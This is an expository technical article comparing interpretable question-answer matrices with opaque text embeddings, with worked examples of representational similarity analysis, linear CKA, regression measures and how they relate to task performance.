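# Geometric similarity between question-answer matrices and opaque embeddings

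## Question-answer matrices and opaque embeddings

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents an item, such as a word, a text or an image, with similar items getting similar lists. Search engines and many other language systems use embeddings that a neural network has learned from large amounts of data. These work well, but the individual numbers have no stated meaning. Another way to describe the same items is to ask a fixed set of questions about each one and record the answers in a table, which a person can read column by column. The table usually leaves out some of the information in the learned embedding, and how much it seems to leave out depends a good deal on how one measures it.

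### Two matrices over the same items

For a collection of n items, the question-answer matrix X is an n by q matrix with one row per item and one column per question. Each entry is the answer to one question about one item, coded as 0 or 1, or as a rating if the question allows for degrees. The opaque embedding Y has rows for the same n items in the same order, and d columns, one per learned dimension, where d need not equal q.

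Here is X for three short texts and three yes/no questions, with 1 for yes:

| Text | Is it about sport? | Is it about money? | Does it mention a person? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The striker scored twice in the final. | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The central bank raised interest rates. | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The club sold its striker to repay a loan. | 1 | 1 | 1 |

As a hypothetical example, the row of Y for the first text might begin (0.21, −0.67, 0.05, 0.40) and continue for several hundred more numbers. We can compute how similar two texts are from either matrix. Y gives only a similarity score, but with X we can also explain the similarity. For example, the first and third texts are alike because both concern sport and both mention a person.

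### Why the columns of an embedding have no names

*Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (Opitz, Möller and colleagues, 2025) describes how a text embedding is usually made. A network turns each token (a word or a piece of one) into a vector, transforms those vectors through many layers, and then reduces them to a single vector, often by averaging. The number of entries in that vector does not depend on the length of the text. To compare two texts, one computes the dot product of their vectors, or the cosine similarity, which is the dot product divided by the product of their magnitudes.

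The training fixes how items relate to one another and leaves the axes open. Carrington, Bharath and Preston (2019), in *Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings*, show this for older methods such as word2vec and GloVe, which learn one vector per word. These methods fit two matrices, U for contexts and V for words, and the training objective depends on them only through the product UV. For any invertible matrix C,

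(UC⁻¹)(CV) = UV,

so CV fits the corpus exactly as well as V does. Let C be a rotation. Two words at (1, 0) and (0, 1), turned by 45 degrees, land at about (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). They are as far apart as before and still at right angles, yet every coordinate has changed. Whatever one might have read into the first column has gone. *Optimal Allocation of Embedding Dimensions under Finite-Sample Constraints* (2026) proves a similar result for embeddings learned inside a prediction model: one can rotate or reflect the coordinates, adjust the prediction layer to match, and get the same predictions. A dimension may still happen to line up with something nameable, but nothing in such an objective requires it to.

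Matching columns of X to columns of Y one by one is therefore a poor way to compare them. A rotation preserves only the layout of the items. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) notes that orthogonal transformations (rotations and reflections) preserve both the scalar products and the distances between examples, and geometric comparisons use such quantities. Applying the same rotation to X would also keep its layout, but it would turn every column into an unreadable blend of answers.

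C can stretch some directions and squeeze others, not just rotate them, which changes the cosines between words without changing the fit to the corpus. Carrington and colleagues count d(d+1)/2 − 1 free parameters of this sort, or 45,149 for a 300-dimensional word embedding. So for these older methods, the geometry of Y depends partly on which solution the software happened to return. An encoder trained directly on cosine similarities has much less of this freedom, since stretching its output would change the training loss. Still, Y is only a reference point, not ground truth about the items.

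One reason to replace an opaque embedding with a list of answers is that people can interpret the answers. Opitz and colleagues note that a search user may want to know why the system returned one document and left out another, but a single similarity score mixes shared meaning, loose relatedness, paraphrase and word overlap. In medicine, Tang, Lin and colleagues (2026) argue in *QIME* that unlabelled dimensions hinder error analysis and clinical auditing. Benara, Singh and colleagues (2024) observe in *Crafting Interpretable Embeddings by Asking LLMs Questions* that in neuroscience or social science the interpretation is often the whole purpose of the model, so an accurate black box does not give researchers what they need.

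*A General Framework for Producing Interpretable Semantic Text Embeddings* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compares the titles of two medical studies, one on cocoa and cognition in elderly people, the other on dark chocolate and blood pressure. Both get a yes to "Is the content related to personal health or well-being?", but only the cocoa study gets a yes to "Is the research aimed at understanding or treating neurological conditions?". The benefit of these answers is that anyone can check them against the titles and dispute them.

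### Where the answers come from

For most of the history of such matrices, people supplied the answers. The glossary *What we mean when we say semantic* traces the idea behind them to the classical view, held by Aristotle among others, that a complete list of features defines a concept. Psychologists have collected "semantic feature norms" since Eleanor Rosch introduced them in the 1970s, according to Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) in *AI‐Enhanced Semantic Feature Norms for 786 Concepts*. Participants see a word and type in whatever properties come to mind. Researchers then standardise the phrases into features, often marked simply as present or absent. Kivisaari, Hultén and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic feature norms*, gave their Finnish participants fifteen blank fields per word, showed each word to about 35 people, merged synonyms, and kept a feature if at least a tenth of the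 respondents had listed it for at least one concept. For the British norms described in *The Centre for Speech, Language and the Brain (CSLB) concept property norms*, 123 participants worked through 866 concrete concepts, thirty per session. In the best-known set, as described in *The Primacy of Experience in Language Processing*, each concept has a vector over thousands of features.

The results of a listing task are flawed as X because a zero shows only that nobody mentioned the feature, not that the feature is absent. In an example from Suresh and colleagues, people list "has a long neck" for giraffes and swans and hardly anything else, but when asked, most agree that a duck, a beer bottle and a cello have long necks too. Asking about each feature directly removes the ambiguity. For *Zero-Shot Learning with Semantic Output Codes* (2009), Palatucci, Pomerleau and colleagues had workers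 on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, answer 218 questions about each of 60 words. The questions included "is it manmade?" and "can you hold it?", and workers answered on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely yes). The ratings form a complete 60-by-218 question-answer matrix.

It is also about as large as one would want to make by hand, because filling it takes n times q judgements. Suresh and colleagues had 786 concepts and roughly 8,200 features, or some 6.4 million pairs. They collected human judgements on about 10,500 of these and chose among language models using the pairs on which all participants agreed. Flan-T5 XXL then judged every empty cell of the human matrix, and GPT-4o rechecked each cell that Flan-T5 XXL had marked true. This raised the average number of features per concept from about 20 to about 700. Some of the additions may be false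 positives, but X changed greatly even though the concepts and features stayed the same, so a claim about "what the questions capture" should also specify who or what answered them.

In QA-Emb, the method of Benara and colleagues, a language model reads one text and one question at a time and answers yes or no. Each answer becomes one entry in a matrix covering every text and every question. No weights need training, so the main task in building the representation is choosing the questions. In their main study, they asked 674 questions about ten-word stretches of spoken stories to predict listeners' brain responses.

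Cost and wrong answers limit this approach. Sun and colleagues estimated that answering 10,000 questions about the 8.8 million texts of a standard search collection would take 4.4 billion model calls, even with twenty questions per prompt, and cost about $245,000 at the 2024 prices of a cheap model. When Benara and colleagues tested the question "Is the input about math research?", the models answered yes for most texts, including ones from chemistry and other quantitative fields. The column labeled with that question therefore records something closer to whether a text contains numbers and notation.

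An alternative that takes less computation is to predict the answers from an existing embedding. In CQG-MBQA, the system of Sun and colleagues, a language model answers each question for only about 1,000 sample texts. A frozen pretrained encoder turns each sample text into a vector, and one small classifier per question learns to predict the yes or no from that vector. For a new text, the encoder runs once, every classifier outputs a probability, and each probability above a threshold (0.5 by default) becomes a 1. *Interpretable Text Embeddings Based on Hierarchical Questions* (Oda, Chuang and colleagues, 2026) follows the same design with 100 sample texts per question. Benara and colleagues tried a version that replaces the separate language model calls with a single smaller network with 674 outputs.

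Tang and colleagues offer a variant without classifiers. It embeds both the questions and the text, and assigns a 1 to the 256 questions whose vectors are closest to the text's vector. This is fast, but a 1 now means that the question is relevant to the text, not necessarily that the answer is yes. For example, a report that found no adverse drug reactions is highly relevant to "Does the text describe adverse drug reactions?", even though the answer is no. In every system that starts from a ready-made embedding, X is a function of that embedding, so X and Y are not independent if the same embedding is also used as Y.

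### How the questions are chosen

Palatucci and colleagues chose their 218 questions to reflect psychologists' conjectures about how the brain encodes meaning, with many on size, shape, surface and use. Benara and colleagues define the ideal more formally as the set of questions whose answers best predict the target. Because nobody can search all possible yes/no questions, they prompt GPT-4 for candidates. Six prompts produced 674 questions. Some asked the model to draw on its knowledge of neuroscience or to brainstorm properties of narrative sentences, and others showed it examples from the data. They then prune the questions, either with the elastic net, a regression method that drops uninformative questions, or by asking GPT-4 which ones suit the task. In a small clustering experiment, pruning with GPT-4 cut 100 general questions to about 26 per dataset.

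Sun and colleagues object that questions obtained this way tend to be too generic, and that the answer to many of them is yes for nearly every text. This is a fair objection for any comparison of items, since a column with the same answer in every row doesn't help distinguish them. They instead have the language model generate questions from contrasts between items. In their example, the goal is to separate whales and dolphins from sharks, giraffes and eagles. "Does it live in water?" also includes sharks, and "Is it a mammal?" also includes giraffes, but a question about echolocation picks out only the whales and dolphins.

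In practice they embed 6.8 million texts and sort them into 5,000 clusters. For each cluster the language model sees 6 texts from inside it, 18 from the nearest other clusters (hard negatives) and 18 from elsewhere (easy negatives), and writes ten questions that should get a yes for the first group and a no for the rest. Each question then faces a test on ten freshly sampled texts, five from inside the cluster and five from outside:

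quality = (share of yes inside the cluster) − (share of yes outside it).

A question with four yeses inside the cluster and one outside scores 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The procedure takes up to four of the best questions per cluster and discards near-duplicates, meaning any question whose embedding has a cosine similarity above 0.8 with that of a question already kept. This leaves 9,614 of a possible 20,000 questions.

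Oda and colleagues repeat this at several depths. They start from 40 broad clusters and split each into five, three times over, writing questions at every level. The second level has 861 questions, the third 3,462 and the fourth 13,914. To give each specific question a parent one level up, they rewrite the questions as statements and use a textual inference model to pick the broader statement that the specific one most probably implies. Readers can then replace a long list of detailed questions with a shorter list of parents. Tang and colleagues keep the contrasts but also give the language model the medical concepts that occur in each cluster, drawn from a standard ontology, so that the questions follow clinical distinctions rather than quirks of style.

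The clusters used to build a contrastive set come from an opaque embedding, so the questions target distinctions already present in that embedding. Such a set should probably resemble the embedding fairly well in its broad layout but be less reliable on differences within a cluster, which the prompts did not cover.

### The shortfall and two ways to measure it

A fourth text in the table might read, "The goalkeeper saved a penalty in the final." It is about sport, not money, and it mentions a person, so its row is (1, 0, 1), the same as the row for the text about the striker who scored twice. No calculation on X can distinguish the two texts, but an embedding very probably does. The difference between scoring and saving is a small part of the shortfall, which is the information about the items that Y contains and X does not.

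The size of this piece depends on the measure. A geometric measure uses only the two matrices. It may correlate the pairwise dissimilarities in X with those in Y (representational similarity analysis), compute the overlap of their inner-product matrices (linear centred kernel alignment), or predict the embedding dimensions from the answers and measure the variance left unexplained. Kivisaari and colleagues used both dissimilarities and regression to compare human feature norms with word2vec. A task measure tests how well each matrix predicts or retrieves something outside both, such as topic labels, people's similarity ratings or brain responses. The shortfall on that task is Y's score minus X's score.

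This difference can be negative. Sun and colleagues give the example of a sentence meaning roughly that most people like Apple, and its negation. Averaging word vectors gives the two sentences similar embeddings because they share nearly all their words, but the answer to a single question, whether most people like Apple, distinguishes them. A geometric measure based only on how closely X reproduces Y does not reward that distinction and may even count it as a mismatch.

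Suppose there are two question sets for a large news archive, one about sport, money and people, and the other about sport and penalty saves. Few articles mention a penalty save, so that question barely affects the overall layout, and the broad set will probably match the embedding better. But only the narrow set is useful to an editor looking for penalty saves. The geometric measure and the task measure would then rank the two sets in opposite orders. In other cases they agree, and the geometric measure, which needs no labels, could be used instead of the task measure. The question is when the two measures rank question sets differently, and why.

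## Three geometric measures on one worked example

Geometric measures can give results that conflict with each other and with results on a task, even for two questions about four texts. This example uses an invented two-dimensional embedding. The first dimension separates texts about sport from texts about finance by a wide gap, and the second separates texts that mention a person from texts that don't by a narrow gap. Question L (for the large gap) is "Is it about sport?" and question S (for the small gap) is "Does it mention a person?". The answer to each question is the sign of the corresponding coordinate.

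| Text | Row of Y | L | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| B | (3, −1) | 1 | 0 |
| C | (−3, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| D | (−3, −1) | 0 | 0 |

Both columns of Y have mean zero. Their squared entries add up to 36 and 4, so the second column accounts for a tenth of the total variance. X can be the L column, the S column, or both.

### Representational similarity analysis

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) began in neuroscience, where *Representational similarity analysis* (2008) proposed it because nobody could say which unit of a computer model corresponded to which channel of a brain recording. Nobody can say which question corresponds to which embedding dimension either. *Representational geometry* explains that comparing distances between items avoids this problem because it doesn't require mapping one set of dimensions onto the other.

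The first step is to compute a dissimilarity for every pair of items, separately in X and in Y. For yes/no answers, the simplest choice is the Hamming distance, which is the number of questions on which two items differ. (Dividing by q gives the share of questions instead and doesn't change any result below.) For Y, we use the Euclidean distance. Each set of dissimilarities forms an n by n matrix that is symmetric with zeros on the diagonal, so only the n(n − 1)/2 entries above the diagonal matter, which is six in this example.

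| Pair | Distance in Y | Hamming, L | Hamming, S | Hamming, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C–D | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A–C | 6 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B–D | 6 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A–D | 6.32 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| B–C | 6.32 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The second step is to list the entries of each matrix in the same order and correlate the two lists. *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, for example, uses the Spearman correlation, which replaces every value by its rank and computes an ordinary correlation on the ranks. Tied values share the average of the ranks they occupy. The distances in Y therefore have ranks 1.5, 1.5, 3.5, 3.5, 5.5 and 5.5, and those from L have 1.5, 1.5, 4.5, 4.5, 4.5 and 4.5. After subtracting the mean rank of 3.5 from both lists, the products add up to 12 and the squares add up to 16 for Y and 12 for L, so the correlation is 12/√(16 ×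 12) = 0.87. S alone gives 0. Both questions together also give 0.87, but the ties are different. Pairs at distances 6 and 6.32 in Y are tied under L, while pairs at distances 2 and 6 are tied when both questions are used.

Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, prefer rank correlation because a model may predict the order of the dissimilarities correctly without being linearly related to the measured values. Rank correlation seems a sensible default for a count of differing answers too. But Pearson correlation on the same six pairs gives −0.44 for S, 0.998 for L and 0.56 for both, so adding S to L lowers the correlation sharply, which the ranks don't show. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* sorts the options by how literally one takes the predicted distances. Rank correlation uses only their order, Pearson correlation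 also uses the relative sizes of the gaps between them, and the cosine between the two lists additionally treats a predicted zero as a real zero.

### Linear centred kernel alignment

Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) works with inner products instead of distances. First subtract each column's mean from X and from Y. The answers to L become 0.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −0.5, and Y stays as it is. Then compute

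CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖²_F / (‖XᵀX‖_F ‖YᵀY‖_F),

where ‖·‖_F, the Frobenius norm, is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries.

For S alone, YᵀX has entries 0 and 2, so the numerator is 0² + 2² = 4. XᵀX is 1, and YᵀY has 36 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its norm is √(36² + 4²) = 36.22. The score is 4/36.22 = 0.11. For L alone, the numerator is 6² = 36 and the score is 36/36.22 = 0.994. With both questions, the numerator is 36 + 4 = 40, but ‖XᵀX‖_F rises from 1 to √2, so the score is 40/(1.414 × 36.22) = 0.78.

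The formula compares columns with columns, and it is not obvious that it has anything to do with the layout of the items. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* supplies the link, an identity:

‖YᵀX‖²_F = the sum, over all pairs of items i and j, of (XXᵀ)ᵢⱼ(YYᵀ)ᵢⱼ.

The entries of XXᵀ are the inner products between items, so the right-hand side measures whether items that are similar in X are also similar in Y. For S, the diagonal contributes 10 and the other entries contribute −6, which again gives 4. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) interprets the normalised score as the cosine of the angle between the two centred inner-product matrices. For a large collection, the identity also lets one compute the d by q matrix YᵀX without building any n by n matrix.

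### Regression in both directions

The third measure asks how well the answers predict the embedding. In the answers-to-embedding regression, every dimension of Y is a weighted sum of the centred answer columns, with the weights in a q by d matrix B. The score is the share of Y's total variance that the best weights reproduce:

R² = 1 − min_B ‖Y − XB‖²_F / ‖Y‖²_F.

This is the variance-weighted R², since a dimension with more variance contributes more to both norms. S reproduces the second coordinate exactly and the first not at all, so it scores 4/40 = 0.10. L scores 36/40 = 0.90, and S and L together score 1.00. The regression form of the shortfall is one minus this score, which is 90% for S, 10% for L and 0% for both together.

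Swapping X and Y gives the embedding-to-answers regression, or probing. Since each answer is the sign of a coordinate with only two values, a linear function of Y recovers it perfectly, and R² is 1.00 for all three question sets. So a high score in this direction does not mean that the questions cover the embedding, and a single question can achieve it. A low score is informative in another way, because it means that some answers are not linearly available in Y, as might happen with the negated sentence about Apple and an average of word vectors. (For yes/no answers many researchers would fit a classifier here and report its accuracy.)

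*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) makes the score symmetric by taking the lower of the two directions, which stops a representation that merely contains the other from scoring highly. In the example, this gives 0.10, 0.90 and 1.00. The separate directions are more useful than their minimum for measuring the shortfall, though, because only one of them concerns what the questions miss.

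With hundreds of questions, many of them overlapping, ordinary least squares becomes unstable. Ridge regression adds a penalty on large weights, minimising ‖Y − XB‖²_F + λ‖B‖²_F, and has the solution

B = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY.

Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, write the same problem for one target at a time and average the error over items, so their λ equals the λ used here divided by n. For the four texts, λ = 1 halves every weight. The position predicted for text A from the two questions moves from (3, 1) to (1.5, 0.5), and R² falls from 1.00 to 0.75. That penalty is far too large for such clean data. With noisy answers, some shrinkage usually improves predictions for new items, and one chooses λ by testing several values on items left out of the fit.

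R² should also be computed on items left out of the fit. We can leave out one text at a time, fit an unpenalised regression with an intercept to the other three, and compare the summed squared errors with the total of 40. R² stays at 1.00 for both questions together, but drops from 0.90 to 0.60 for L alone and from 0.10 to −2.6 for S alone. When A is left out, C is the only remaining text with a yes to S, so the regression on S places A at (−3, 1), on the wrong side of the large gap. Having only four texts exaggerates the effect, but a negative score on new items is valid and means that the predictions were worse than predicting the overall mean for every text.

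Scores on the fitted items can be meaningless. With four texts and an intercept, any three linearly independent columns of centred answers reproduce Y perfectly, whatever the questions are. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* proves more generally that a measure unaffected by invertible linear maps cannot distinguish between full-rank representations with at least as many dimensions as items. Fitting Sun and colleagues' 9,614 questions to 5,000 texts could therefore give an uninformative R² of 1.00.

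### When one more question lowers the score

The scores below come from the unpenalised fit to all four texts. The last column, a task measure, gives the number of texts one can label correctly by the sign of the second coordinate.

| Questions in X | Linear CKA | Spearman RSA | R², Y from X | R², X from Y | Labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 0.11 | 0 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 4 of 4 |
| L | 0.994 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 2 of 4 |
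| L and S | 0.78 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4 of 4 |

L alone cannot solve the labelling task because A and B have identical rows but opposite labels, as do C and D. Adding S solves it. The regression score also rises to its maximum, because L and S together predict Y completely. But CKA falls from 0.994 to 0.78, and Spearman RSA does not change. Anyone who used CKA to choose between these two question sets would pick L alone, which gives each text the same row as a text with the opposite label. S alone scores lowest on every measure that compares the layouts or predicts Y, but it solves the labelling task perfectly.

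CKA falls because the two questions have equal variance in X, but their counterparts in Y differ ninefold. In this layout, adding S lowers CKA whenever the second coordinate has less than √2 − 1 (about 41%) of the first one's variance. Real questions overlap and real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, so the example shows that such a reversal can happen but not that it is common. Still, it is not unusual for an embedding's variance to be concentrated in a few directions.

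Almudévar and Ortega's results help show what CKA measures. They compared 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 trained vision models, and measured how well one layer predicts another under increasingly flexible maps: a rotation, a rotation with one overall scale factor, and any affine map (a linear map plus a shift). Among fully connected networks, the fit by rotation and scale tracked CKA closely (R² of 0.937) and RSA almost as closely (0.912). The same fit on the four texts gives 0.10 for S, 0.90 for L and 0.80 for both, the same ranking as CKA. With both questions, the best rotation and rescaling puts the texts at (±2, ±2), but their correct positions are (±3, ±1). Regression can stretch each question separately, so it reaches 1.00.

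RSA can have this freedom too. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* describes a weighted version that multiplies each feature's squared distances by a non-negative weight before adding them up. Weights of 36 for L and 4 for S reproduce the squared distances in Y exactly: 4 for A–B, 36 for A–C and 40 for A–D. *Visual features as stepping stones toward semantics* fits weighted models of objects, with up to 234 category and feature dimensions, to brain responses and similarity judgements. However, RSA with fitted weights loses some of its simplicity and, like a regression, has to be scored on held-out items.

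### What each measure ignores

A measure is invariant to a change if the change leaves its score the same. The table shows the effect of applying each change to Y while X stays fixed. RSA here compares Euclidean distances by rank, and both regressions are unpenalised and have an intercept.

| Change to Y | RSA | Linear CKA | R², Y from X | R², X from Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift (the same vector added to every item) | same | same | same | same |
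| Rotation or reflection | same | same | same | same |
| Overall scale | same | same | same | same |
| Any invertible linear map | can change | can change | can change | same |

RSA and CKA are symmetric, so exchanging X and Y does not change their scores, but the regressions are not symmetric. An invertible linear map of a regression's predictors does not change its score, but one applied to its target can. Applying the map to X swaps the last two entries in the bottom row.

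Stretching the second coordinate of Y by a factor of three is an invertible linear map that moves the texts to (±3, ±3). CKA becomes 0.71 for either question alone and 1.00 for both, and the answers-to-embedding R² becomes 0.50, 0.50 and 1.00. The stretch does not change the texts, the answers or the labels a linear rule can assign. Carrington and colleagues showed that such stretching leaves the fit of word2vec and GloVe to the corpus unchanged, so for these models the training objective alone does not determine whether S "explains" 10% or 50% of the embedding.

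One response is to use a measure that ignores stretching on both sides, such as canonical correlation analysis, which finds the weighted sums of columns in the two matrices that correlate most strongly. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* argues against it as a default, on the grounds that networks trained from different starting points develop similar large directions and that distances dominated by those directions have proved useful in practice. That argument seems sound for encoders whose distances people use, but it is weaker for an embedding that serves only as the input to a freely fitted linear model.

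Several common variants lack some of the invariances in the table. Ridge regression with a fixed λ depends on the scale of its predictors, so coding yes as 2 instead of 1 weakens the effect of the penalty. Harvey and colleagues note that shifts and rotations don't change the accuracy of a ridge-penalised linear decoder with an intercept.

RSA's behaviour depends on the chosen distance. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) states that RSA is invariant to rotation if the distance is. Cosine distance is invariant to rotation but not to shifts. For the original four texts, it orders the pairs as Euclidean distance does. Adding (10, 0) to every text's vector in Y makes A and C the closest pair and changes Spearman RSA from 0 to 0.85 for S and from 0.87 to −0.43 for L. Centring Y before computing cosines prevents this.

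Correlation distance is another option in software such as *THINGSvision*, a toolbox for extracting network representations. It is one minus the Pearson correlation between two items' vectors, computed across dimensions. It is not invariant to rotation, because it subtracts each item's mean across dimensions, and that mean depends on the axes. In the example, it groups the texts by L in the original axes and by S after a 45-degree anticlockwise rotation. The effect is much larger in two dimensions than it would be in hundreds, but when an embedding's axes are arbitrary, there is little reason to accept any dependence on them.

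The same problem affects a popular summary of the regression, the plain average of R² across embedding dimensions. For S alone, the two R² values are 0 and 1, so the average is 0.5. L also averages 0.5, although it explains nine times as much variance. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees makes each new dimension an equal mixture of the old ones. S then explains 0.1 of the variance in each dimension and L explains 0.9, so their averages change to 0.1 and 0.9. The variance-weighted averages are 0.10 and 0.90 both before and after the rotation. Rescaling every column of Y to unit variance before the regression, as many analyses routinely do, brings the problem back because it makes the weighted average equal to the plain average.

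Karasan (2026), in *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations*, studied a different statistic that also depends on the choice of axes. It counts significant components using reference values obtained by shuffling each hidden dimension separately. Changing a language model's hidden axes while keeping its outputs the same changed the count for 1,141 of 1,200 contexts, even though the variances along the principal directions stayed the same.

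Invariance to rotation is a drawback for X, because its columns have fixed meanings. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) point out in *Similarity of Neural Network Models* that treating rotated representations as equivalent makes no sense when the axes have a fixed meaning, such as a scale from bright to dark. Rotating X would make its columns unreadable, but with Euclidean distances every score in the table would stay the same. These measures can estimate what a question set misses, but they don't measure how readable it is.

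### What yes/no answers do to distances

With q yes/no questions, the Hamming distance can take only q + 1 values. A thousand texts form 499,500 pairs, so twenty questions produce many ties, while distances in an embedding are almost all distinct. Spearman correlation handles these ties badly, because it can give a coarser question set a higher score merely for having more of them. Suppose six pairs have distances in Y ranked 1 to 6, and a coarse question set correctly sorts them into three near and three far, with ties inside each group. It scores 0.88. A finer question set that gets the same two groups right but orders the pairs within each group at random scores 0.77 on average. The coarse set has no more correct information, and scores higher only because it leaves the pairs within each group tied.

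Nili and colleagues therefore recommend a different coefficient, Kendall's τ_a, when some of the models predict ties. It counts the pairs of distances that both matrices put in the same order, subtracts those that they put in opposite orders, and divides by the total number of pairs, including ties. Both question sets then score 0.6 (the finer one on average). *Integrative and distinctive coding of visual and conceptual object features* uses τ_a because its sparse dissimilarity matrices predict complete dissimilarity for many pairs of objects. However, τ_a is slow to compute for large collections. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* recommends ρ_a, the average Spearman correlation when ties are broken at random, which has a simple formula. For the four texts, ρ_a is 0 for S and 0.69 for both L and the pair, instead of 0.87. The ranking of the three sets does not change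 here, but it could in a comparison between twenty questions and two thousand.

A question that rarely gets a yes, such as "Did someone save a penalty?" asked of a general news archive, has little effect on RSA and CKA. If a share p of the items gets a yes, the variance of the column is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for an even split but 0.0099 when one item in a hundred gets a yes. The evenly split question separates about half of all pairs of items, and the rare one about 2%. Ridge regression also shrinks the weights of rare questions more. With 1,000 items and λ = 10, a question uncorrelated with the others keeps 96% of its unpenalised weight if its answers split evenly, but only 50% if the yes rate is 1%.

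Scaling every column to unit variance is the obvious remedy, but it can give rare questions too much weight. Two items that disagree on the even question then lie 2 units apart along that column, while two that disagree on the rare question lie about 10 apart. A single yes to the rare question, whether correct or a language model's error, can therefore dominate an item's distances to all the others. Unpenalised regression avoids the choice of scale because rescaling a predictor doesn't change the fit, but a question with ten yeses in the whole collection still provides very little data for estimating its coefficient.

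The distance between rows of answers can also be measured in several ways. Hamming distance counts the questions on which two items differ, so it treats a shared no as agreement. Jaccard and cosine distance both ignore shared noes. Jaccard distance is one minus the number of questions to which both items get a yes, divided by the number to which at least one does. Cosine distance is one minus the number of shared yeses divided by the geometric mean of the two items' yes counts. Suppose there are 100 questions, and two texts have two yeses each, none in common. They differ on 4 questions. Two other texts with 20 yeses each, 17 of them shared, differ on 6. The first pair is closer by Hamming distance, but its Jaccard distance is 1, the maximum, while the second pair's is 0.26.

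The right measure depends on what a zero means. In a feature-listing study, a zero records only that nobody mentioned the feature, so a shared zero is poor evidence of similarity, and Jaccard or cosine is the better choice. If someone has answered every question for every item, a no is a real answer, and Hamming distance uses it. Hamming distance also stays the same when a question is reworded so that yes and no swap. If L becomes "Is it about something other than sport?", no Hamming distance changes, but the Jaccard distance between A and B rises from 0.5 to 1. In the four-text example with both questions, switching from Hamming to Jaccard lowers Spearman RSA from 0.87 to 0.43. Cosine is undefined for D, which has no yeses.

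The choice of distance does not affect a rank correlation for Tang and colleagues' system, which gives every text exactly 256 yeses. When all rows have the same number of yeses, each of the three distances depends only on how many yeses two texts share, so all three put the pairs in the same order.

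## What theory says geometry implies for tasks

On the four texts, question S solves the labelling task and question L cannot, yet S has a far lower linear CKA. Although the formula for CKA contains no labels, CKA is an average over tasks. Its ranking of the two questions differs from their ranking on the labelling task because of which tasks the average includes and how much each one counts.

### CKA as an average over decoding tasks

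Harvey and colleagues start from a single task. Let z be a target with one number per item, such as +1 for every text that mentions a person and −1 for every text that doesn't. A linear decoder predicts z by a weighted sum Xw of the centred answer columns, with the weights w that maximise

(1/n) zᵀXw − ½ wᵀGw.

The first term grows as the prediction lines up with the target. The other is a penalty that stops the weights from growing without limit, and the positive definite matrix G determines what the penalty applies to. Setting the gradient to zero gives

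w* = (1/n) G⁻¹Xᵀz.

The output of this decoder, its readout, is Xw* = K_X z, where K_X = (1/n) XG⁻¹Xᵀ. The same steps for the embedding give the readout K_Y z. The decoding similarity for the target z is the inner product of the two readouts:

(K_X z)ᵀ(K_Y z) = zᵀK_X K_Y z.

To cover many tasks, we can treat z as random and take the average. A number equals its own trace, and cycling the factors inside a trace doesn't change its value, so the average is tr(K_X E[zzᵀ] K_Y). The n by n matrix E[zzᵀ] contains the average product of the target values for every pair of items. If the targets have unit variance and are uncorrelated between items, E[zzᵀ] is the identity I, and the average is tr(K_X K_Y).

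If G = bI, which penalises only the size of the weights, then K_X = XXᵀ/(nb). In that case, tr(K_X K_Y) is proportional to the sum of (XXᵀ)ᵢⱼ(YYᵀ)ᵢⱼ over all pairs of items, which is the numerator of linear CKA. Dividing tr(K_X K_Y) by the square root of tr(K_X K_X) · tr(K_Y K_Y) cancels the constants and gives exactly linear CKA.

Now take G = C_X, where C_X = XᵀX/n is the covariance matrix of the answers. The penalty then applies to the size of the readout, and the decoder becomes ordinary least squares. The normalised average is now a score from canonical correlation analysis (CCA). If X and Y have equally many columns, it is the mean of the squared canonical correlations. Adding the two penalties, G = C_X + λI, gives ridge regression. For the four texts, the three choices lead to quite different scores:

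| G | The penalty applies to | Measure | S | L | L and S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bI | weights | linear CKA | 0.11 | 0.994 | 0.78 |
| C_X + λI, with λ = 1 | both | ridge version | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| C_X | readout | CCA | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.00 |

The scores differ because the decoders scale the patterns in a target by different factors. With G = I, each weight is the covariance between a column and the target, and the readout multiplies that weight by the column again. A column therefore counts in proportion to its variance, which is 9 for the sport coordinate of Y and 1 for the person coordinate. Least squares gives both coordinates a factor of 1, but it would do the same for a direction of Y that contained only noise, which is a reason to be careful with CCA.

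### Which tasks the average contains

One way to draw targets with E[zzᵀ] = I is to label each text by a coin toss. Such a target gives two paraphrases opposite labels half of the time, so it would not be a useful classification task. Most of it is noise that a decoder with few columns cannot predict, and that part contributes nothing to the average. The rest is an equal mix of all the patterns that the decoders can pick up, so CKA treats every direction in target space alike. Real tasks are a small and uneven sample of those directions. For example, an archive might only need labels for topics and people.

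In the example, we can replace I with zzᵀ, where z = (1, −1, 1, −1) represents the single task "sign of the second coordinate". With b = 1, the readout from Y is (1, −1, 1, −1) and the readout from S is (0.25, −0.25, 0.25, −0.25). These are proportional, so their normalised score is 1. The readout from L is zero for every text, so the numerator is 0 and the normalised score is undefined, because a zero readout has no direction. L and S together also score 1.

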